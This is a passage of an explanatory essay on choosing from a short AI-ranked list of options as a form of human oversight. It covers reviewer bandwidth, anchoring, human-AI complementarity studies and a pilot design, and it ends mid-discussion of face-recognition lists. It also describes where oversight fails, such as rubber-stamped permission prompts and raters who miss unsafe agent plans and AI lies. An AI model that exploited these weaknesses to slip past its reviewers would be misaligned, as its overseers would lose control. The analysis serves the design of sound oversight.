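# Choosing from a Short List of Finalists as a Form of Human Oversight: How Many Options to Show

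## What a finalist list is and why it limits the reviewer's choice

Choosing from a finalist list splits a decision between an automated system and a person. The system ranks many candidates, and the person picks one from the few at the top. Suppose a hospital has to move its patient records to new servers. An AI system writes 1,024 plans for the move, scores them, and shows the head of IT the four with the highest scores. She reads them and picks one, and the hospital carries it out.

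The 1,024 plans are the *pool*, which has size n. The *ranker* is the system that orders the pool and passes on the top candidates. The four plans on the screen are the *finalist list*, and its length, k, is the *list size*. The *reviewer* is the person who chooses from the list. When k = 1, the reviewer gets only one plan, so the ranker alone determines the choice. When k = n, the reviewer gets all 1,024 plans, and the ranker contributes at most their order.

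This arrangement appears in several fields. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) describes a doctor who must put one of n labels on a medical record and sees only an algorithm's top k. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) calls the algorithm a "curator" and gives Netflix and Spotify as examples. In AI safety, Eric Drexler of the University of Oxford proposed an "open agency" model, in which generative models write many different plans, other systems help to compare them, and most are discarded. The model is attractive for safety because each plan is a document that people can inspect before anything happens. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, adds that in this model "choice is a human function", while AI systems help to evaluate and explain.

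Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system, and that requires people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. To intervene, people must be able to see that something is wrong and have the power to do something about it. Without that power, they are responsible for preventing harm but have only an illusion of control. Choosing from a finalist list may or may not give the reviewer that power. If the four plans differ in ways that matter and the head of IT can tell, her choice changes what happens to the records. If all four would lose a tenth of the records and she has to pick one anyway, she becomes responsible for a loss she could not prevent.

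### Approving one plan, or reading all of them

A more familiar design shows the reviewer a single recommendation (k = 1), which she can accept or reject. This takes little of her time, but she has nothing to compare the plan with, and if she rejects it, she has no plan at all. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of control, in which a person takes part in every decision, degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to review.

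Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, an AI programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

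People may still be able to judge single proposals. The evidence against this is limited because Anthropic was arguing for automatic checks, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and most prompts in ordinary use are probably for safe, routine commands. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the *plans* it proposes, and those too come one at a time. The number and triviality of the prompts may well weaken review more than the yes/no format does. A reviewer shown fifty finalist lists a day could also end up just clicking on the top item. But a list does give the reviewer an alternative to choose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends presenting "a range rather than a point", and showing four plans instead of one is roughly like giving a range instead of a single number.

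At the other end, the reviewer could read every plan. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) deals with a routine kind of court review on which staff typically spend about four minutes per case. At that pace, reading the hospital's 1,024 plans would take 68 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the four finalists. Four minutes is surely too little for a server migration plan, and at half an hour each, the full pool would take 512 hours.

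People still tend to check everything. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most set out to grade every test by hand and compare their marks with the AI's. Some groups then proposed checking only a subset, such as tests with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse. Regrading every test is thorough, but it means the AI saves no work, and it becomes impossible when there are more tests than the reviewer has time to grade.

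### Why a few options can beat one or many

The most obvious reason for a short list is the reviewer's limited *bandwidth*, meaning how much she can take in and decide in the time available. Bandwidth can be measured in items, minutes or bits. Two other reasons apply even if she has plenty of time. People often find it easier to compare a few things than to judge one in isolation, and the ranker and the reviewer may make different mistakes.

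Part of the case for comparing options comes from experiments reviewed in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999). In one, participants imagined that they owned a consulting firm and said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the language the firm needed and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with higher grades and $26,800 to the one with more experience. Participants who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 against $31,200. The explanation is that students know what a 4.9 average means, but hardly anyone knows whether 70 programs is a lot until they can compare it with 10. Migration plans contain many numbers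 like this. A reviewer may not know whether six hours of downtime is a lot until they see another plan that needs only one hour.

Comparing options changes people's judgements but does not necessarily improve them. For the programmers it arguably does, since the firm is paying for experience. It is harder to tell whether comparison improved judgements in another experiment from the same review, which concerned a money dispute between neighbours. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each. When they saw the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable.

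*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers cleaner evidence that comparison makes judgements more consistent. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, both by rating each one from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings. The comparisons required far more judgements (45,900 against 3,750), but they still produced higher agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the counts. Experts can agree and still be wrong. Comparisons also rank things without showing how good any of them is, so the head of IT can be quite sure which of four plans is best and have no idea that all four are poor.

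*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compares physicians with language models on written medical cases and finds that they often make different mistakes. In 46% to 51% of cases, depending on the model, an individual physician and the model ranked the correct diagnosis differently, or only one of them listed it. A finalist list can make use of some of these differences, because a doctor may recognise the right answer that the model put third. Donahue and colleagues show with a formal model that such narrowing can help even a reviewer who could have considered the whole pool. But the language models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, and in those cases individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time. A doctor who could choose only from the model's list would have missed all of these diagnoses. The reviewer's different knowledge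 can therefore correct the order of the finalists, but it can't bring back a candidate that the ranker has already cut.

### Who does the selecting, in bits

One can put a number on how much of the selection each party does. A bit is the amount of information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Getting from 1,024 plans to one takes ten halvings, so the whole selection is worth log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The ranker goes from 1,024 plans to four, which takes eight halvings. The reviewer goes from four to one, which takes two. In general:

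log₂ n = log₂(n/k) + log₂ k

The term log₂(n/k) is the ranker's share and log₂ k is the most the reviewer can contribute. For the hospital, at four minutes per plan:

| Plans shown (k) | Ranker's bits | Reviewer's bits, at most | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 minutes |
| 32 | 5 | 5 | about 2 hours |
| 1,024 | 0 | 10 | about 68 hours |

To contribute one more bit of information to the selection, the reviewer has to read twice as many plans. The head of IT would have to read 32 plans to do even half of the selecting.

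A pick from four conveys the full two bits only if all four options were equally likely to be picked. If the head of IT picks the top plan 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other three, each pick conveys about 0.63 bits on average. The same arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no answer, which can convey at most one bit. At Claude Code's 97% approval rate, a permission prompt yields no more than about 0.19 bits, while the plans, with 39% rejected, could yield up to 0.96.

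Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses a related measure for any process that steers towards outcomes it prefers. It takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts how many halvings it takes to get down to that share, so a one-in-a-million result measures about 20 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this figure shows how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. One solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than another and only slightly better. The same objection applies to finalist lists. The hospital's ranker would still score eight bits if it had thrown out 1,020 plans at random, and the reviewer's two bits give very little real choice if the four finalists are nearly identical.

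The measure can also greatly understate the importance of a contribution. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Setting it correctly takes one bit. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects a plan that would wipe the patient records supplies at most one bit, but the hospital should care about that bit more than the ranker's eight.

### Saying "none of these"

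A reviewer has that veto only if the design includes a *refusal option*, the right to answer "none of these" and send the case back. This gives the head of IT five possible answers instead of four, which raises the maximum information her answer can carry from 2 bits to about 2.3. The increase is small, but refusing is the only answer that helps when all four plans are bad.

To refuse the list, the head of IT needs to know only that these four plans won't do. If she wants a plan that isn't on the list, she has to search the other 1,020, which the list was meant to spare her, or propose one of her own, as the physicians did with the diagnoses that the models had missed. The reviewer in Donahue and colleagues' model can't refuse the list or go outside it, and has to choose one of its k items.

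But refusing every plan doesn't produce a better one. Somebody has to show the next four or have the system write new ones, and meanwhile the records stay on the old servers. The number of plans that come back also affects how the reviewer judges them. Hsee and colleagues describe a home buyer who turns down every house on the market and then accepts or rejects new ones one at a time as they come up. She may well end up with a quite different sort of house from the one she would have picked from a group. If the hospital's system answers each refusal with one new plan, the head of IT loses the chance to compare plans just when her refusal has shown that she is paying attention.

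### Coverage against selection accuracy

The chance that the reviewer chooses the best plan depends on two probabilities. *Coverage* is the probability that the list includes the best plan, or an acceptable one if that is all the hospital needs. *Selection accuracy* is the probability that the reviewer picks the best plan when it is on the list. "Best" here means best for the hospital, and the ranker may use a different standard. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* calls an algorithm and a human aligned if they agree on the value of every item, and misaligned but "top-aligned" if they agree only on which item is best. A ranker that gives more weight to speed than to safety will reliably list the plan it ranks highest, but may leave out the one that is best for the hospital.

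*Anchoring*, the pull of the ranker's order or scores on the reviewer's judgement, makes selection less accurate. A reviewer tends to judge a plan more favourably when it is listed first with a score of 94. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Anchoring also reduces the benefit of having a reviewer who makes different mistakes from the ranker, because an anchored reviewer tends to repeat the ranker's mistakes. In Donahue and colleagues' model, a fully anchored reviewer does worse than the ranker alone.

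*Complementarity* means that ranker and reviewer together do better than either does alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding aim of oversight, above catching the system's errors and taking over when it fails. There are also other reasons to have a reviewer. Someone who usually picks slightly worse plans than the ranker, but dependably refuses the catastrophic ones, could still be well worth the hospital's money.

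The list size is hard to set because a longer list usually improves coverage but reduces selection accuracy. It is more likely to contain a good candidate, but the reviewer is less likely to recognise it. Going from four plans to eight helps the hospital only if a better plan ranked between fifth and eighth, and the head of IT must either read twice as much or give each plan half the attention.

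## Checking that a person's choice improves on the ranking

Before the hospital decides between showing the head of IT four plans and eight, it should find out whether to show her more than one. The plans she picks from a list might be worse than the ones the ranker puts first. If so, the hospital pays for her time and gets worse migrations, and it would do better to set k = 1 unless she catches disasters.

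Donahue and colleagues built their model to answer this question. In the model, n items have a true order from best to worst. The ranker has an imperfect version of that order and shows its top k items to the reviewer, who has her own imperfect version and picks the item she ranks highest among the k. They succeed only if she picks the best of all n items, so even the second best counts as a failure. This criterion is strict, but the model also makes the favorable assumption that the ranker and reviewer are aligned and all their mistakes are noise.

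### A model of noisy rankings

To work out how often each mistake happens, Donahue and colleagues mostly use the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings that dates from 1957. It starts from the number of pairs that an ordering gets the wrong way round. Suppose there are just three migration plans, and A is truly better than B, which is truly better than C. The ordering B, A, C has one wrong pair (A and B). The ordering C, B, A has three. An ordering with d wrong pairs gets the weight

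e^(−φd)

where φ (phi) is the accuracy parameter of whoever does the ranking. At φ = 0 all orderings are equally likely, so the ranking is guesswork. As φ grows, the true order takes up more and more of the probability. At φ = 1, each extra wrong pair makes an ordering about 2.7 times less likely. Dividing each weight by the sum of all six, which is 2.056, turns the weights into probabilities:

| Ordering | Wrong pairs | Weight at φ = 1 | Probability |
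|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.368 | 17.9% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.135 | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.050 | 2.4% |

Suppose the ranker and the reviewer both have φ = 1 and make their mistakes independently. Either one alone finds the best plan when A comes first, which happens in the top two rows, with a total probability of 48.6% + 17.9% = 66.5%.

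Now the ranker shows two plans and cuts the one it ranks last. It cuts C if its ordering is A, B, C or B, A, C, so the reviewer sees A and B in 66.5% of cases. It cuts B if its ordering is A, C, B or C, A, B, so the reviewer sees A and C in 24.5% of cases. In the remaining 9.0%, it cuts A, so the reviewer can't choose it.

When the reviewer sees A and B, she picks A if her own ordering has A above B. Three orderings do (A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B), and their probabilities add up to 73.1%. A and C are easier to tell apart because C is two places worse than A. A is above C in the first three rows of the table, and their probabilities add up to 84.4%.

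| Plans on the list | How often | She then picks A | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 66.5% | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| A and C | 24.5% | 84.4% | 20.7% |
| B and C | 9.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 69.3% |

Together, the person and the ranker find the best plan 69.3% of the time, while neither finds it more than 66.5% of the time alone. The list includes the best plan in 91.0% of cases (coverage), and the person picks it in 76.1% of those cases (selection accuracy). Multiplying the two rates gives 69.3%. Coverage would drop to 66.5% if the list had only one plan, and selection accuracy would drop if it had all three.

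A gain of 2.8 points is small for adding a second judge, but it comes entirely from avoiding C, the worst plan. The pair ends up with C in 6.2% of cases, compared with 9.0% for either judge alone, and with B exactly as often as either judge alone. A hospital that mainly wants to avoid a disaster should therefore value the list more than it would based on the size of the gain alone.

### Why a list of two helps two equal judges

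Donahue and colleagues prove that this also holds for more than three plans. If the list has two options, and the ranker and reviewer are equally accurate and independent, together they do better than either would alone for any pool of three or more.

The proof compares "good events", in which the ranker puts another item first but the reviewer picks the best one, with "bad events", in which the ranker puts the best item first but the reviewer picks another. The list helps if good events are more likely in total than bad events.

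In one good event, the ranker orders the plans C, A, B and the reviewer orders them A, B, C. She sees C and A, and picks A. Swapping A and C in both orderings changes the ranker's to A, C, B and the reviewer's to C, B, A. She sees the same two plans but now picks C, which makes this a bad event. Swapping A and C again restores the original orderings, so every good event has exactly one bad twin and every bad event has exactly one good twin. It is therefore enough to compare each good event with its twin.

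In the ranker's ordering, the best item stood directly below the ranker's favourite, since the list has only two places. Swapping them corrects exactly one wrong pair, so the ranker's ordering is more likely in the bad event than in the good one. In the reviewer's ordering, the swap moves the best item down, which creates a wrong pair with every item it passes. The other item moves up and may correct a pair with each item in between, but its pair with the best item is now wrong, so the reviewer's ordering gains at least one wrong pair. If the ranker and reviewer are equally accurate, this at least cancels the ranker's improvement, so no bad event is more likely than the good event it is paired with, and some are much less likely. In the example, the good event has two wrong pairs in total and the bad one has four, which makes the good event about 7.4 times as likely. Over all cases with three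 plans, good events add up to 18.64% and bad events to 15.87%, a gain of about 2.8 percentage points.

If both judges guessed at random, all twins would be equally likely and the list would bring no improvement. The proof also requires the list to have only two items. On a longer list, the best item might be ranked fourth, and moving it to the top could correct several of the ranker's wrongly ordered pairs at once. The guarantee then no longer holds, though a longer list may still help.

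In some good events, the ranker and the reviewer together choose the best plan when neither would have chosen it alone. For example, A is the best of three plans, the ranker orders them C, A, B, and the reviewer orders them B, A, C. Both have the wrong favourite, but the ranker cuts B and the reviewer then chooses A over C.

### When one of them is the better judge

The hospital's ranker and its head of IT will hardly be equally good. For three plans and a list of two, the formulas of Donahue and colleagues give the range of rankers with which the pair still beats both of its members:

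| Reviewer alone finds the best plan | Weakest ranker that still helps her | Strongest ranker she can still improve on |
|---|---|---|
| 50.6% | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| 66.5% | 58.7% | 70.4% |
| 86.7% | 80.7% | 87.9% |

A good reviewer can gain from a moderately worse ranker. In the last row, the ranker can be six points worse than she is and still help her, but her choice starts to do harm once the ranker is more than about one point better.

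The reviewer's skill matters more than the ranker's. A decent ranker puts the best plan on the list nearly every time, so improving it adds little coverage, while improving the reviewer directly improves the final pick. Suppose one judge finds the best plan 74.2% of the time and the other 66.5%. Together they find it 74.3% of the time if the better judge chooses last, but only 71.4% if the worse one does. In the second case, the hospital would have done better to use the ranker's top plan without review. Donahue and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations with ten items and a different model of noise, in which each judge sees every item's true value plus a random error.

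Where the AI is the better judge, the calculated results are better when the person draws up the list and the AI chooses from it. This is awkward for human oversight because it takes the final choice away from the person.

### A reviewer who believes the ranker

So far, the reviewer has judged the options independently of the ranker. Donahue and colleagues model anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. Her ordering scatters around the true order when w = 0, as above, and around the ranker's order when w = 1. For values in between, they count the pairs that her ordering reverses relative to each of these two orders, then average the two counts, with weight w on the ranker's.

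They prove that a fully anchored reviewer makes things worse at every list size from two to n − 1, however accurate the ranker and reviewer are. The reason again comes from comparing each bad event with its good twin. Swapping the two items in both orderings doesn't change the probability of the reviewer's half of the event, because she measures everything against the ranker's order. But it makes the ranker's half more likely, because the best item moves to the top. Each bad event is therefore more likely than its good twin. The reviewer has no information that the ranker lacks, so she departs from its first choice only by accident.

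Partial anchoring is more realistic. With the three plans, two on the list and φ = 1 for both, the weights give:

| Anchoring weight w | The pair finds the best plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 0.75 | 58.6% |
| 1 | 55.2% |

The ranker alone achieves 66.5%, so the gain disappears once the weight reaches about 0.22. Fairly little deference is enough to make the reviewer useless here, at least for finding the best plan.

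Donahue and colleagues simulated an equally accurate ranker and reviewer choosing among five items, using every list size and five anchoring weights. The two together did better than either alone only if the anchoring was weak, the list was short, or both. With stronger anchoring, the best list size could fall to one, because each further option gives an anchored reviewer another chance to abandon the ranker's first choice for no good reason.

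### Whether real teams beat their better member

Most human-AI teams that researchers have measured don't outperform their better member working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23.

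The average combines gains and losses. When people were the better judges, teams outperformed both members by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying photos of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and both together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and both together 69%. They suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. That isn't quite the mechanism in Donahue's model, and in most of the decision tasks the AI gave a complete answer instead of a list, but the model and the studies show a similar split. AI has become a much stronger judge since 2023, so more teams now do worse than the AI alone.

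In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe seven clinical case studies with a "dominance trap", where people stop correcting an algorithm that is far better than they are. They also found that teams could still succeed despite some automation bias, as long as the people and the AI made different mistakes.

The average may be too pessimistic, partly because the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition where participants learned the right answer after each case. Results with such feedback averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the person and the AI working alone, and those without it averaged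 0.17 below. The difference is uncertain, and none of the experiments varied feedback on purpose. Still, a head of IT who never hears how her migrations turned out has little chance of learning when the ranker is wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a finalist list. It took questions on which an AI model was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the AI's own 37.7% by less than one question out of 122. They improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. They tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

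Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to prevent this by showing raters up to three candidate answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence. The tasks included detecting lies by AI models and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Without help, groups of three raters scored 62.5% by vote, and the model scored 65.3%. The raters and the model often failed on different questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. With the list, the raters scored 61.7%, and their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

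People who chose from the list often passed over a right answer that was on it. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of tasks and 16% on another. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time.

The order can't have anchored these raters, because it was random. The rationales may have persuaded them, or people may also have found the model's favourite the most plausible. Either way, the reviewer's mistakes resemble the ranker's, which in Donahue's model is as harmful as anchoring. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, prove a similar result for teams that combine two answers according to confidence. Such a team can outperform its individual members only if the correlation between their errors stays below a threshold, which falls as the number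 of possible answers rises.

Neither study settles the question for the hospital. The raters were paid online workers, not heads of IT. Shi and colleagues also caution that they compared conditions without establishing cause. Their assistant had no web search, which may explain part of a 26-point drop on one set of factual questions. But their results show that a short list with hidden scores isn't enough to keep a reviewer independent.

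Other ways of dividing the work have done better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The AI scored 87.7% and people, by majority vote, scored 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised the overall score to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict. Showing the verdict together with the AI's reasoning or confidence made people worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. People who read two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts, the condition most like a list of two, did about as well as people with no help.

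Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they scored, which slightly inflates the result. A later round with more practised raters still gave 90.3%, but by then the evidence no longer helped them, and the fullest display of the AI's reasoning and verdicts made results worse. A test in a reviewer's first week may therefore not predict how she performs in her sixth month.

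*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that keeps the judgements separate. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 points on average, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Its serious drawback for oversight is that it lets more of the AI's mistakes through. When the AI disagreed with the first person and was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice and disagreed with it kept their own answer 80% of the time. The method still does better on average because the AI is usually right.

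Some teams of people and AI outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who worked with a language model scored about 10% above the better of the two. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 expert quiz players who could decide when to use AI agents beat both the agents alone and players without agents. A wildfire-fighting game with lists of varying length is another example. So a reviewer can improve on the ranking, but the hospital can't assume that this will happen.

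### Running a pilot

The hospital can test this on past migrations where it knows the best plan or a panel of experts has agreed on one. For each case, it records the ranker's top plan, the plan a reviewer picks from the whole pool without help, and the plan a reviewer picks from the finalist list. Different people should do the two reviews, since anyone who has studied a pool already has an opinion about its finalists. Nobody can read 1,024 plans, so the pools have to be smaller, perhaps twelve plans each. That makes it too easy for the ranker to include the best plan on the finalist list, so the pilot will measure selection accuracy better than coverage.

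A list of two plans is a sensible starting point. It takes the reviewer the least work, and it is the size for which the theory predicts a gain when the judges are equal and independent.

The reviewer's unaided picks show whether she has anything to contribute. Shi and colleagues define "opportunity" as the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI is wrong, and "risk" as the share in which the AI is right and the person is wrong. In their data these were 12.7% and 15.5%. Even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers can't improve on the better judge by more than the smaller figure. There is little point in designing a list for the head of IT if she is almost never right when the ranker is wrong.

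The picks from the list then show how much of the opportunity survives. Campagner and colleagues classify cases by whether the person alone, the AI and the final decision were right. Adapted to a list, the cases in which the two disagree and one of them is right look like this:

| Ranker's first choice | Reviewer without help | Pick from the list | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The list kept her correction |
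| Wrong | Right | Wrong | She lost it, through anchoring or because the ranker cut the plan |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The ranker corrected her |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | She overruled a good recommendation |

The second row should be split by whether the best plan was on the list. If it was and she chose another, the problem may be the display or the rationales. If it wasn't, the problem is the ranker.

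Whether k should exceed 1 depends on how many more correct choices the reviewer makes than the ranker would alone. This is the number of cases in which the reviewer's pick from the list is right and the ranker's first choice is wrong, minus the number in which the reviewer's pick is wrong and the ranker's first choice is right. Donahue calls the first kind of case a good event and the second a bad event.

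A small pilot can detect serious harm but not a modest gain. In the three-plan example, the independent reviewer adds 2.8 points, and it would take about 3,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that. A fully anchored reviewer subtracts 11.3 points, which a pilot could detect with about 150 cases. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had about a 5% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gain they observed from combining human and AI answers. A hospital with 150 old cases can find out whether its reviewer is mostly following the ranker with some added noise, but if her choices score about the same as the ranker's, it still won't know whether she helps a little.

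Averages can also hide the most serious mistakes. When Shi and colleagues gave raters a list, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% on unsafe plans but rose on safe ones. The hospital should include some cases in which the top-ranked plan would lose records, and count those separately. It should tell reviewers after each case which plan was best, because they need this feedback to learn when to overrule the ranker. It should repeat the pilot once they have had some practice.

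If the list still does worse than the ranker alone, making it longer is unlikely to help. The hospital could send the head of IT only the cases where the ranker's confidence is low, or show her the evidence about each plan without the ranker's arguments for it. If neither works, it can show her only the top-ranked plan (k = 1) and let her veto it, provided the pilot shows that she rejects plans that would lose records.

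## Finding out how many options the reviewer can compare

The pilot shows the hospital whether the head of IT, choosing from two plans, does better than the ranker. If she does, the hospital still has to find out how quickly her selection accuracy falls as the list gets longer. It shouldn't just use one of the famous numbers psychologists have published for human limits as the list size.

### Memory, reaction time and throughput

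The best-known estimate comes from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller reviewed experiments in which people repeated a string of digits, letters or words they had just heard, and they usually managed about seven. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) lowered the figure to about four, using experiments that stopped people from rehearsing the items or grouping them into larger units.

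Both numbers measure how much people can hold in mind once the items are gone. The head of IT doesn't have to memorise her finalists, because they stay on her screen. Each plan also has a cost, a downtime, a way of undoing the move if it fails and dozens of other features, so someone who can hold four items in mind might remember only four features of a single plan. If she writes the features into a table, memory matters much less.

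Hick's law, from experiments that William Hick published in 1952, is about speed. People watched up to ten lamps and pressed the matching key as soon as one lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, m:

time = b × log₂(m + 1)

where b is a constant for each person. Going from seven lamps to fifteen costs no more time than going from three to seven. If reading plans worked like this, long lists would be cheap. But Hick's participants already knew which key went with which lamp, and they only had to notice which lamp was on. The head of IT has to read a plan before she knows whether it is any good, so eight plans take her about twice as long as four.

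Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Other skilled activities, such as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, give similar figures. At this rate, choosing one of four plans, which takes two bits, would take a fifth of a second. The head of IT needs at least 16 minutes because nearly all her effort goes into reading and judging the plans, so the speed at which she could express a choice doesn't show how many she can judge well.

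In a more useful experiment from Miller's paper, listeners heard one tone at a time and said which of a known set it was. They rarely confused two or three tones, but they made more mistakes as the set grew. The information each answer conveyed about the tone, calculated from the right and wrong answers, stopped rising at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming one of six tones without error. The hospital can test its own reviewer for a similar limit, though hers may be much higher or lower.

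### Choice overload

Marketing researchers have studied a different problem, *choice overload*, in which extra options make people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made the idea famous with *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000). Collins recounts in *Not the jam study again* that they set up a tasting table with either six or 24 jams in an upmarket grocery store on two Saturdays, and gave everyone who came to it a coupon for a dollar off.

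The larger display attracted 60% of customers, compared with 40% for the smaller one. But according to *Customers given too many choices are 10x less likely to buy*, a post on the site sive.rs, only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. So out of every hundred customers, about two bought jam from the display of 24 and twelve from the display of six. Customers at both displays tasted an average of 1.5 jams, so having four times as many options didn't lead them to examine more. A reviewer with a long list may likewise examine no more options than one with a short list.

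Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options*, pooled 63 conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but results varied a lot. In some experiments extra options put people off, and in others they made choosing easier and people more satisfied. Scheibehenne and colleagues could not identify any circumstance that was enough by itself to produce overload.

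*What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect* (2009), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports three studies with 598 participants that tried to produce overload. Overload mostly did not appear. According to the British Psychological Society's account, having to justify the choice was the only factor tested that made it stronger. This is a little worrying for oversight, since the people who oversee AI systems usually have to justify their choices.

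Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice overload*, found that overload was more likely when the decision was difficult, the options were complex, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to choose with little effort. Once Chernev and colleagues took these conditions into account, the number of options did have a significant overall effect.

However, some findings support showing more options. Wikiversity's *Overchoice and motivation* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Reutskaja and colleagues in which people's feeling that they had too little choice predicted dissatisfaction more reliably than feeling that they had too much. Evan Polman found in 2012 that overload reversed when people chose for someone else, as a reviewer does, and they were more satisfied after choosing from many options than from few.

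The head of IT faces a difficult decision between complex options, so a long list could well make her put it off. The hospital most needs to know whether she will choose correctly, but none of this research measures that, because there is no correct choice of jam. Chernev and colleagues list the usual measures of overload as satisfaction or confidence, regret, putting off the choice, and likelihood of switching to another option. A reviewer can be content with a list of eight and still pick the plan that loses the records, or pick the best plan and worry about it for weeks.

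Putting off the choice matters to the hospital because a reviewer who is allowed to refuse can escape a tiring list by answering "none of these". In the hospital's records, that looks the same as a refusal based on careful reading. The hospital can tell them apart only by giving her lists that it knows contain a good plan and checking whether she refuses the long ones more often than the short ones.

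### Finding a face in a ranked list

Police forces and passport offices already use finalist lists to identify faces, a task with a right answer. Software compares a photo of someone with a database of thousands or millions of faces and shows an officer the most similar ones in a "candidate list". The officer picks the face they think belongs to the same person, or decides that none does. In an experiment, the researchers know the answer, so they can score the officer's choice.

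Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the length of such lists, first for novices and then for experienced reviewers. With lists of 100, both groups found the right person less often, picked wrong people more often, took longer and felt less confident. Correct answers tended to come quickly. When people searched without success, they seemed to resort to guessing, often wrongly. A slow answer to a long list may therefore indicate difficulty rather than care.

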